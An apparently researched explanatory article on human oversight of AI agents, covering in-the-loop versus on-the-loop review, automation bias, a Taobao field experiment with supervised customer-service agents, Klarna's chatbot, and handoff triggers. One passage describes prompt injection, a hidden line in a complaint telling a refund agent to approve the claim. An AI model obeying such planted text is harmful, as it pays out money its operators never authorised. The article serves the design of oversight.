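# Human-in-the-loop design for AI agents: when to keep human oversight and how to hand cases to staff

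## What it means to keep a person in the loop

Human-in-the-loop design means building automated systems so that people take part in some of the decisions. The idea is older than modern AI. Engineers worked on it for aircraft and chemical plants, and military planners and lawyers argued over it for autonomous weapons. It is now an everyday business question because companies give AI systems work that clerks used to do, such as answering complaints, refunding purchases and flagging suspicious payments, and must choose which cases staff will still see.

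An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act as well as answer. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents from chatbots by the cycle they work in. An agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In the post's example, Claude files an expense claim by reading photographs of receipts from a business trip, sorting the amounts and submitting them through the employer's software. If the software flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy. A chatbot could only have explained how to file the claim. The harm an agent can do depends heavily on its tools. An agent that can only read order records can misinform a customer, but one with permission to write to the payment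 system can give money away.

### Four positions for the person

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $40 kettle arrived cracked, attaches a photo and asks for the money back. The shop's agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the returns policy and prepares a refund. A member of staff could step in at four points.

A staff member can oversee an agent that handles refunds in several ways. She can approve each refund after the agent fills in the form and before any money moves. She can watch live cases while the agent sends refunds by itself, and stop any that look wrong. She can check a sample afterwards, such as fifty of last week's refunds, and change the agent's instructions if she finds that it has been paying for kettles that customers dropped themselves, though this won't recover the money already paid. Or she can hear appeals, reviewing a claim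 afresh when a customer objects to the agent's refusal.

A human is in the loop when the agent cannot complete a case or action until a person has decided, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The process produces no decision without the gatekeeper's contribution, whereas the person at the switch can redirect a process that would run anyway. For example, if the responsible staff member is at lunch, a refund that needs her approval waits until she returns, but a refund she has ten minutes to veto goes out when the time is up.

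Baum and Laux also place later checking on the loop, but as a weaker form, because it corrects the agent's future behaviour and does not change the decision already made. Oversight is still live after a delay if the reviewer can act before the decision takes effect. For example, a shop has live oversight if it holds the day's refunds until someone checks them in the evening. An appeal is a mixed case, because the agent can refuse a refund on its own, but the appeal cannot end without a person. Appeals also miss refunds granted by mistake, because the customers who receive them do not appeal.

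The person's ability to undo an action matters as much as her place in the process. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the person has been notified but has no control. An action's reversibility window is the time during which someone can still undo it without added loss. This window may last weeks for store credit, but it may end before anyone looks at a transfer to a stranger's bank account.

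### Conditional autonomy

A company can choose different degrees of human involvement for different cases. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, describes four degrees, ranging from a person approving every action to a person only observing and perhaps auditing later. At a level between these, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. This is a form of conditional autonomy, in which the system works alone under stated conditions and must call on a person when those conditions aren't met.

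The term comes from the levels of driving automation, a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (full) that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) defines Level 3, "conditional driving automation", as a system that does all of the driving within its permitted conditions, with a "fallback-ready user" who must respond when it signals for help. This user doesn't have to supervise the system, whereas a Level 2 driver must do so throughout. At Level 4, no one has to be ready to respond. In one of the standard's examples, a car is driving itself through freeway congestion when it comes upon emergency crews diverting traffic after a crash, and it prompts the person to take over.

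An office agent might be permitted to issue refunds of up to $50 on orders less than thirty days old, from accounts with no earlier claim. A trigger is a rule or signal that puts a case outside these conditions. An escalation is the flagging of that case for human attention, and a handoff is the transfer of the case, and responsibility for it, to a member of staff.

The analogy with cars is only partly right. SAE International requires a car to request help early enough for a typical person to respond, because a car at speed cannot wait. A refund can wait in a queue, so in this respect the office agent is closer to a Level 4 car, which brings itself to a safe stop if nobody answers. The customer bears the delay, as passengers do when Waymo's robotaxis wait for remote staff.

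A harder problem, in both cars and offices, is that the system has to detect when it has reached its limits. A rule can flag an amount above $50, but that rule won't catch a forged photograph of a cracked kettle. SAE International expects the person in the car to react to obvious failures, such as a broken suspension part, even when the system makes no request. A clerk who isn't looking at the case gets no comparable warning. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations. It reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks. These results are encouraging about when Claude asks questions, but they are little evidence about cases in which an agent is confident and wrong.

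*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a less capable one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. A shop could therefore keep an approval step for an agent that rarely errs, though it would need a reason to.

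### Five reasons for keeping a person

Companies, regulators and researchers usually give five reasons for keeping a person in the loop. Each is a claim about what the person adds, and it needs testing case by case because it may hold for a fraud desk but not for a marketplace.

The most common reason to keep a person in the loop is better accuracy, since the person is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so testing before launch will miss some failures. But the person may miss them too. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* notes that the idea assumes people decide better than AI, which is not always true. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk scores made some people's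 decisions worse, even though those people formally had the final say. Finding out whether a person improves accuracy requires comparing the agent alone with the agent plus a person on similar cases. A field experiment with a customer-service agent at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, is directly relevant to this question.

The second reason is to guard against people who try to cheat the system. Agents are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent has to process, such as a line in a complaint telling it to approve the claim. Anthropic uses several layers of defence against this but says that even together they are no guarantee. A person reading the complaint would probably ignore the hidden line. She might well believe a forged photograph, though, and a clerk who sees one claim at a time would struggle to notice that forty accounts have sent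 in the same kettle.

Companies may also want a person in the loop so that someone is accountable for the decision. IMDA insists that people remain accountable for what agents do, and warns that responsibility becomes diffuse when model developers, software vendors and the deploying company all contribute to the result. Naming an employee for each decision gives people someone to complain to, but if that employee lacked the time or authority to decide differently, the company has mainly found someone to blame.

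The fourth reason is that people may accept a decision against them more readily if a person made it or at least heard their side. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that one reason for keeping operators was that the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component. She had industrial plants and aircraft in mind, but a buyer who loses a dispute over $40 may care more about getting an answer the same day than about who decided.

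When the law requires human oversight, a company must comply whether or not the person improves anything. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux observe that its wording seems to require a human in the loop, and that a clerk who approves everything unread could meet that requirement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which in their view calls for a person outside the chain of decision who is prepared and able to intervene. They conclude that a good overseer in this role, known as "on the loop", may protect people better than a perfunctory one in the loop.

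These reasons do not all call for putting people at the same point in the process, so a company that says it keeps people "for safety" still has to specify where. To stop a fraudulent payment, someone or something has to act before the money leaves. A fair appeal may be enough for people to accept a decision, and someone may have to review many cases together to find a pattern of fraud across accounts.

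### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Research on pilots and plant operators gives two reasons to doubt that a person in any of these positions will do what the designer expects.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut off an engine. All of them did, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. The refund clerk faces a milder version of this problem. Her screen shows the photograph, the order and a line reading "recommended: approve", which is quicker to read than the other two.

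Mitchell and colleagues report that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends this, and adds that reviewers should give a written reason whether they agree or disagree, so that agreeing also takes effort. These steps take time, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike a system designed to make them rely on it less.

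The other difficulty is that people who only monitor a system lose skill and awareness. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process control, is the classic statement of this problem. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including taking over when something goes wrong. But manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in suddenly by an alarm lacks that feel when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual.

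Monitoring is also hard for people. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is also unclear how the operator can judge those decisions. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

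The decay of knowledge probably carries over to office work. A clerk who sees only the difficult refunds that an agent passes on will gradually lose her sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, and new staff may never acquire it. The time pressure carries over much less, because most refund disputes can wait an hour. Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so this is a real advantage of office work over flying, unless the company removes it by setting a target of one case a minute.

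Mitchell and colleagues apply the whole argument to today's agents and also claim that overseeing weakens the abilities it requires. Some of the evidence on AI in their position paper is early, including developers' accounts of their own inattention and a study of brain activity during essay writing. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent needs the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. That reply gives me reason to expect slower adaptation, but not to think adaptation impossible. They also describe approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate, which users of coding agents often complain about.

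### Speed against scrutiny

All of these problems get worse with volume. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a day and a careful review takes five minutes. A clerk working without breaks can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so the shop would need more than a hundred clerks to review every request properly, and would have saved little by buying an agent. With ten clerks, it can either let the queue grow, so that customers wait days for a decision the agent reached in seconds, or have the clerks spend half a minute on each case, in which case they will mostly agree with the agent.

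Review capacity is the number of cases that staff can examine properly in a given time, and it limits oversight wherever the person is placed in the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of control, one that becomes rubber-stamping at high volume. Reviewing only overall results works at any volume but reveals harm to an individual late. The book recommends combining these forms of control according to the stakes, with a person in the loop above a certain value or where the customer is vulnerable, and lighter supervision elsewhere. If the shop's agent passes 2% of its 10,000 daily requests to staff, three clerks can give each of those 200 requests the five minutes it needs. The other 9,800 customers get an immediate answer, and whether it is the right one depends on how well the triggers selected the 200.

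## Taobao's customer-service agent and the staff who took over its chats

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a large test of such triggers on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. A randomly chosen group of service workers supervised an AI agent that answered some of the site's customers, while a second group answered all their customers themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results for 647 workers and 680,676 chats. One of the paper's five authors works for Alibaba.

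In 2024, Taobao employed about 38,000 service workers to answer customers' questions about payments, deliveries and after-sales problems. They handled up to a million chats a day during big sales. They are remote gig workers who keep about three chats going at once and are paid for each chat they complete. Customers start with a simple rule-based chatbot. If it can't resolve the problem, a worker takes over the chat and follows a decision tree of prescribed replies and actions. Disputes between buyers and sellers, some of which Alibaba has put to juries of users, are a separate matter.

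### How the agent and its supervisors worked

The agent, which Alibaba developed in May 2024, runs on a large language model. It identified the customer's problem from their orders, earlier chats and answers to its questions, then applied the same decision trees as the workers. Alibaba let it handle only standardised problems, labelled "AI-eligible", which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study. More than half of these chats concerned payments, compared with about 7% of Taobao's chats overall. About an eighth concerned after-sales problems, compared with nearly half overall.

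Each AI-eligible chat had one responsible worker, who could watch the agent's conversation on a dedicated screen and take over at any time. Because nobody can follow every line of several chats at once, Alibaba added two monitoring algorithms. One tracked the customer's intention and raised an alarm when the conversation moved outside the AI-eligible categories. The other raised an alarm when it detected wording that suggested frustration or doubt about the service. Either alarm passed the chat to the worker, who then had to finish it.

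In one example from the study, a customer had paid 653 for a product and was refunded only 598. The agent apologised and said the refund had gone through without a problem, which was accurate for the refund it had found but didn't help the customer. The worker who took over found that the missing money was a service fee the customer had left out of the refund request, and refunded that too.

Wang and colleagues call this a human-in-the-loop system, but the worker is on the loop until she takes over, because the agent can finish a chat without her. The system has conditional autonomy, with two automatic triggers and one that depends on the worker's judgement. The automatic triggers respond to the customer and don't check whether the agent's answer is right, so a customer who politely accepts a wrong answer sets off neither. A worker who took over could look up the conversation and the order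 history, a basic form of handoff package.

Alibaba used employee numbers to assign 302 workers to supervise the agent and 345 to a control group. Nobody had the agent in the first two weeks of August. The supervisors had it from 15 to 31 August, and on 1 September Alibaba began giving it to everyone. Wang and colleagues use difference-in-differences, which compares how each group's results changed between the two halves of August. This removes the effects of lasting differences between workers and of anything that affected all of them on the same day.

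The agent never served a group of customers without a supervisor, so the experiment can show how an agent and a worker together compare with a worker alone, but not how much the worker added to the agent. Still, chats about problems the agent couldn't handle would presumably have failed without a person.

### Faster chats and lower ratings

AI-eligible chats became 15.5% shorter when the agent handled them under supervision. Wang and colleagues report 16.8% because they read the estimate directly off a logarithmic scale without converting it. Customers also rated these chats 0.412 points lower on a scale from one to five.

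Taobao's ratings average 3.57, with a standard deviation of 1.77, close to the largest the scale allows, so most customers who rate a chat must be choosing a score at or near one of the ends. The drop of 0.412 points is what would happen if about one rater in ten switched from five stars to one.

Wang and colleagues also count how often customers came back about the same issue within seven days, a rough measure of whether the chat solved the problem. Customers did so after 43% of all chats. The estimated rate for AI-eligible chats is 2.3 percentage points higher with the agent, but this difference is not statistically significant. When they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The agent seems not to have caused a large increase in repeat contacts, but a small increase is quite likely.

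Across all chats, the average chat became 3.2% shorter, and neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly. The drawbacks affected only one chat in seventeen, so a manager who looked only at these totals would have missed them.

The totals also include an improvement in the chats that supervising workers still handled from start to finish, which became 1.8% shorter and were rated 0.091 points higher by customers. The agent took no part in these chats, so the change must have come through the workers. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the workers paying more attention to each chat. In the activity logs, supervising workers switched away from such a chat slightly less often than control workers did, and spent six seconds less away from it, compared with an average of more than 200 seconds. They had as many chats open as before, but the agent was handling some of them.

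The explanation is plausible, but the agent reduced each worker's load only slightly. It took on about 11,500 chats from 302 workers in 17 days, a little over two per worker per day, and workers ended up finishing nearly two-thirds of those. So little relief seems unlikely to have noticeably improved all of a worker's other chats. The hourly analysis's estimate of a 0.058 gain in ratings is easier to believe.

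The balance between the two effects depends on how much work a company gives the agent. If both effects stayed the same size, average ratings would begin to fall once AI-eligible chats passed about 18% of the total. They probably wouldn't, because giving the agent more work also frees more of the workers' time. Still, a result from a site where the agent handled so few chats is a poor guide to a site where it handles most of them.

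### What followed each kind of takeover

Wang and colleagues group the chats that the agent began by whether and how a worker took over. In a technical escalation, the intention monitor raised an alarm because the customer wanted something the agent could not handle. In an emotional escalation, the sentiment monitor raised an alarm because the customer had become frustrated or sceptical. In a human-initiated escalation, the worker stepped in before either alarm. In the remaining chats, nobody stepped in. The table compares each group with similar chats that control workers handled from the start, and converts the durations from the logarithmic scale to ordinary percentages.

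| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Human-initiated escalation | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
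| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No significant change | 0.86 lower |

Technical escalations were the successful ones in this table. Customers who went from the agent to a worker were as satisfied as those who had a worker throughout, and came back as rarely. Their chats took about a minute and a half longer, on an average chat of just under eight minutes. This doesn't necessarily mean more work for the worker, since she was free while the agent handled its part.

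All of the gain in speed came from chats that staff didn't take over. Every kind of escalation made a chat longer than if a worker had handled it from the start, and 65% of the chats ended in an escalation, even though Alibaba had picked these problems as suitable for the agent. So a company that wants to save its customers time should consider how often staff have to take over, as well as how fast the agent is when they don't.

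Emotional escalations were few and account for only about a fifth of the overall loss in satisfaction, weighting each group's drop in rating by its size. They have still drawn attention. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu says the key finding is that a rescue "may not be effective at all" when the customer is already very unhappy. About two-thirds of the loss comes from chats in which nobody took over, so better rescues could not have recovered it. Customers in those chats came back no more often than others, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as well as a worker would, and in half the time, but they still rated it lower.

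Wang and colleagues attribute it to the agent's style of communication. This is a reasonable guess, because the agent and the workers followed the same decision trees, but the experiment did not vary the style, so it cannot confirm this. If they are right, the remedy is to change how the agent writes or which customers it serves, not to add supervision.

All four comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomised results. For each chat that the agent began, Wang and colleagues looked for a control worker's chat that was similar in the type of problem, the customer's history, the tone and urgency of the first message, and the worker's earlier performance. But a chat's group depended on what happened later. Customers in the emotional group had lost patience during the chat, while the customers matched with them only had to start out equally calm. Some of the impatient customers must have had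 problems that no one could solve, and would have lost patience with a worker too. The figures for emotional escalations therefore probably overstate the damage the agent did.

For chats without a takeover, the same bias makes the agent look better than it is. These chats went smoothly, yet they got worse ratings than the workers' chats, which included both smooth and difficult ones. The real loss in satisfaction may therefore be larger than 0.86 points, and the real saving in time may be smaller than 48%.

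The ratings are also limited because customers rated only 17% of chats. Supervising and control workers received ratings equally often overall, but AI-eligible chats are such a small part of the total that an imbalance among them would hardly show. There is a hint of an imbalance, since customers rated 23% of chats in the comparison for emotional escalations and between 15% and 17% in the other three. Frustrated customers may simply be more willing to leave a rating. Alibaba recorded repeat contacts for every chat, so they do not have this problem, and they also rose after emotional escalations.

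The agent ran on a 2024 model, and companies can now buy much more capable ones. The 44.1% of chats that ended in a technical escalation is the figure most likely to have changed, because those were the chats that model could not handle. Lu's judgement that "we are far from being able to automate customer service completely" is based on the same system, so it should also carry less weight now. The low ratings for chats without a takeover may last longer. The agent already resolved problems in those chats about as often as workers did, so a more capable model would have less to improve, except perhaps its politeness.

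### Why frustrated customers were hard to win back

Workers seem to have tried less hard with the customers who needed them most, those whose chats were escalated for emotional reasons. They sent these customers 8.9 messages on average, against 10.0 after a technical escalation and 9.9 after taking over on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues also had a language model score the workers' messages. On samples of 500 chats, its agreement with two research assistants was above 90%. By its scores, workers were proactive, for example by explaining something unasked or following up, in 44% of emotional escalations and about 57% of the other chats. After emotional escalations they also asked fewer useful questions and offered slightly poorer solutions, but they showed the same empathy in all three groups.

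Wang and colleagues suggest that this is learned helplessness, in which people give up after repeatedly finding that their efforts make no difference. Lu says workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

The difference in effort appears in the data, but it could have other explanations. Wang and colleagues point out that workers contributed only 43% of the exchanges in emotional escalations, against 65% in technical ones. Their share would be lower in emotional escalations even with equal effort, because the agent had handled those chats for longer before handing them over. By a late stage there may also be less left to ask, and an annoyed customer may stop answering. The figures are averages that are not adjusted for the type of problem, and the explanation about motives is inferred from logs and transcripts.

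The way Alibaba paid its workers may have contributed to this pattern. For ordinary chats, it multiplied their pay per chat by a quality bonus. For AI-eligible chats, it paid by volume alone, so a worker earned the same whether the agent finished the chat by itself or she had to take over, and she earned nothing extra for handling it well. She therefore had no financial reason to persist when a chat seemed lost. Pay can't explain the whole pattern, because the same rule covered technical escalations, and workers put more effort into those. Still, paying the quality bonus on chats that workers take over would be a cheap thing to try before concluding that these customers can't be helped.

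Wang and colleagues place more weight on timing. Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, when the customer's mood had already soured. Technical and human-initiated escalations came much earlier, when customers were only moderately unhappy. Ratings fell less after human-initiated escalations than after emotional ones, and repeat contacts went down instead of up. They conclude that workers who step in early make an effort to save the conversation because it still seems worth saving.

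The evidence for this is suggestive. The gap in repeat contacts between the two groups, about nine percentage points, is too large to be due to chance. The 0.40-point gap in ratings could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.26. Workers also chose which chats to take over, and may have preferred the ones they thought they could fix. Alibaba's records do not show whether each of these takeovers was for technical or emotional reasons, although Wang and colleagues found both kinds when they read the chats. Early timing may also not be enough, since human-initiated takeovers lowered ratings by half a point while technical escalations, which also came early, did not lower them.

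To test timing better, Alibaba could set the sentiment monitor to go off at the first sign of irritation for a randomly chosen half of its customers and leave it unchanged for the rest. But a more sensitive monitor would also send workers more customers who were never going to get angry. Since even well-timed takeovers made chats longer, these extra ones could use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

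### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

The workers in the experiment supervised the agent while handling other customers themselves, which is one reason they might have missed the moment when a customer's mood turned. Wang and colleagues consider splitting the job, so that one group only supervises and another only deals with customers from start to finish.

Specialists would watch the agent's chats all day, so they might notice trouble sooner, and they would know that taking over troubled chats was their job. But they would lose touch with ordinary problems and spend their days with customers the agent had just annoyed. Lu asks, "Who wants that?" and thinks such workers would need extra training, incentives and recognition.

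Mixed roles keep workers in practice, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. They also allow the improvement in ordinary chats that the experiment found, since specialist supervisors would handle no ordinary chats. Their weakness is that workers take over from the agent late. Wang and colleagues say the choice between mixed and specialist roles depends on each firm's circumstances.

Alibaba tested only the mixed role, so the claims about specialists in this comparison are conjecture, though sensible. The mixed role looks like the better starting point for a company whose agent handles a small share of its chats, as Taobao's did. Two or three supervised chats per worker per day would not keep many specialists busy, and better alarms can partly make up for divided attention. Specialists make more sense as the agent's share grows, or where a late takeover has worse consequences than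 a bad rating.

A company can also avoid the takeover by leaving the conversation with the worker and having AI help her write, as Alibaba had tried earlier. An assistant drafted one message summing up the customer's problem and another offering a solution, and the worker decided what to send. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports that the effect on response times ranged from about 13% faster in one skill group to 9% slower in another, where more customers also came back within ten minutes. Keeping a person in charge of every message therefore does not guarantee better or faster service, and it saves far less labour.

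### Klarna's return to human service

Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, gave its AI a much larger share of the work than Taobao did. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's claim that a chatbot it had built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also said that conversations took two minutes instead of 11 and that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%. It expected a $40 million improvement in profit that year. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had presented the company's results through an AI-generated version of himself to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs.

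But in May 2025 he admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person if they wanted one. At Taobao, an algorithm or the worker decided when the agent should hand over a chat. Klarna's promise lets the customer decide, and she knows better than a sentiment monitor whether she is losing patience.

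The episode was less dramatic than the many accounts that treat it as a company discovering that AI had failed. The new recruitment began as a pilot with two freelancers, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first". Klarna had also never stopped using people for customer service. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped the freelancers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna was still using through outside contractors. One software writer who tested the chatbot in 2024 found that it recited the help pages accurately and then quickly passed him to a person.

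The AI's share of the work did not shrink afterwards either. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported in November that, by Klarna's count, the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. Klarna maintained that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, disagreed. She described customers complaining of generic answers, and she called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment".

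It is hard to judge between them because Klarna has published nothing like Alibaba's experiment. Its headline figures compare results before and after the chatbot was introduced. CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* notes that the company seems to have had few self-service tools before then, so any decent help page might have produced some of the improvement. The claim of equal satisfaction is also hard to reconcile with Siemiatkowski's own remark about lower quality. Both could be true if the chatbot did well on simple questions and badly on the rest, because an average would hide the difference, as it did at Taobao.

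By February 2026 Klarna had settled on two tiers of service. In *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, the trade journalist Mitchell (2026) describes how AI gives everyone the basic service, while people provide what Siemiatkowski calls the VIP experience. Klarna recruits some of these people from among its keenest customers, who work part-time from home. Siemiatkowski says satisfaction with them is "through the roof". According to Customer Experience Dive, he also said that nobody had lost a job in 2024, because Klarna had only stopped using some outsourced staff, who moved on to other clients. Three months earlier, the same publication had reported that Klarna laid off workers.

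Klarna (2026) reports that customer service and operations cost $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year before. Over the same period, the value of purchases rose by 18% and the number of active customers by 8%, so Klarna's spending on these functions fell slightly per dollar of purchases and rose slightly per customer. Because the figure covers more than customer service, it doesn't show how much Klarna spent on service staff.

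EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* reports that in November 2026 Klarna gave a small group of users a separate AI assistant for shopping, bookings and returns. Siemiatkowski had attributed the success of the customer-service chatbot to the number of people who only wanted to know whether they had paid. Returns are more likely to lead to disputes than questions like that.

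## How an agent passes a case to staff

At Taobao, the worker who took over a chat had been supervising it and could already see the conversation. When nobody is supervising the chat, the agent has to pass the case to someone who has never seen it, and a lot of information can be lost.

Suppose a buyer on an online marketplace says a $600 used camera arrived broken, and the seller says it was intact when shipped. The marketplace still holds the buyer's payment. Its agent may collect evidence from both, but a staff member must decide who bears the loss.

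### The steps of a handoff

The handoff starts with a trigger, which in this example is a rule that the agent may not settle a dispute if the buyer and seller contradict each other. Without this rule, the agent might exceed its authority by deciding the case, or keep asking for photographs until the buyer or seller gives up.

The marketplace then freezes the case. The agent can still receive messages and files, but it can't refund the buyer or pay the seller, and the countdown to any automatic payment stops. If the marketplace skips this step, the payment may go out while a reviewer is still reading the case, and she may decide too late to reverse it.

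Next, the agent assembles the handoff package. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a program that monitors an agent and calls in a person when the agent is about to fail. The person receives the conversation, the original request, any partial results and the state of the task, with a summary of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped. Without a package, the reviewer has to ask the buyer for photographs he has already sent. If she gets only the raw conversation, she has to search it for the point in dispute.

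Routing sends the package to someone with the skill and authority to decide. If the camera dispute goes to a clerk who may refund no more than $200, she has to pass it on again, and the buyer waits in two queues. Call centres distinguish a warm transfer, in which the first agent stays to introduce the customer to an expert, from a cold one, in which the customer joins the expert's queue. In the *Customer Service Operations* (2026) model, the most economical policy is always warm for some problems and always cold for others. For the rest, it depends on whether an expert is free and whether other customers are arriving. An AI agent changes this calculation because it can wait at almost no cost. The reviewer's time is still expensive, and she doesn't need to be there while the buyer is online to handle a written dispute about a camera.

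A named person then accepts the case, because otherwise it can sit in a shared queue while each team member assumes a colleague is handling it. The company also needs a fallback for when nobody is free, though this is less urgent for a camera than for a stopped robotaxi.

The marketplace should tell both parties that a person has the case, when to expect an answer and how to send more evidence. A buyer who hears nothing may open a second complaint or ask his bank to reverse the payment, and then two people are handling the same $600 dispute. The seller is easy to forget because he never asked the agent for anything. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues more generally that people affected by an agent need their own channels for notice and complaint, even if they did not give it the task.

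The reviewer decides the case and records her reasons so that whoever hears an appeal can examine them. She then closes the case or returns it to the agent with instructions, such as to pay a refund she has approved. If nobody lifts the freeze, the buyer won't receive the money despite winning the case. If the agent resumes without knowing her decision, it may act on its own earlier view or pay a refund she has already paid.

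### What each trigger catches and misses

The handoff rule in the camera case depends on the type of dispute. Companies can also base handoffs on the agent's uncertainty, a conflict between policies, the customer's request or repeated failed attempts.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on the sum or type of case | Every case that fits the rule, however sure the agent is | Mistakes the rule does not describe, such as forty small claims with the same forged photograph |
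| Uncertainty | Odd or ambiguous cases for which nobody wrote a rule | Cases in which the agent is confident and wrong |
| Conflict between policies | Requests where following one policy would break another | Conflicts with a policy the agent never found |
| Customer's request | Lost patience, and problems the agent has misunderstood | Customers who give up silently or accept a wrong answer |
| Failed attempts | Broken tools, and agents going round in circles | Actions that go through without an error but are wrong |

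A rule based on the amount of money involved or the type of case has a great advantage, because ordinary software can enforce it regardless of the agent's output. But the rule also sends staff many easy cases, and the number depends on where the company sets the limit.

Uncertainty is a more flexible but less dependable trigger for passing on a case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) simulates a model that can pass tasks to a stronger one. As the share of confident mistakes grew, the weaker model got more answers wrong and asked for help less often. The study also includes a small test with real models writing code, in which the weaker model failed 97 tasks. The stronger model solved 54 of them, so even a perfect trigger would have rescued only 56%. The same limit applies to staff, because passing a case to a reviewer with no more evidence or expertise than the agent would gain little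 accuracy.

To notice a conflict between policies, an agent has to find both of them. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents at an imaginary bank whose rules are spread over about 700 documents. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically refuses a higher limit while a dispute is pending. Many agents carried out the requests in the order the customer made them, without working out that the order mattered. With one search method, Claude Opus 4.5 found an average of only 57% of the documents it needed.

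Counting failed attempts is simpler. Xu's monitor calls in a person when, for example, an agent has made the same request to the same tool three times, or when a step takes unusually long. In a test of roughly 500 runs with the monitor and 500 without, the success rate rose from 76% to 84%. But the monitor recorded only three handoffs, one of them successful, so handoffs cannot explain the 44 extra successes. The runs without the monitor also lasted about ten millionths of a second each, far too short for a language model to respond. This test is therefore not good evidence for the trigger, though the trigger is sensible because an agent that has failed three times in the same way will probably fail a fourth time.

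Customers sometimes ask for a person because they hope a person will bend the rules, which is a drawback of honouring every request. But waiting for other signs of trouble also has drawbacks. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, staff rarely won back customers who were already visibly frustrated.

### CHAP: abstentions, short questions and accepted handoffs

Companies usually write their own software for these steps, so a refusal or a correction looks different in each system. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a June 2026 draft by Shahid, Suttie and Black of Brightbeam AI, proposes a common message format. In CHAP, people and agents share a workspace. A program called the Coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules, delivers it and adds it to a permanent log.

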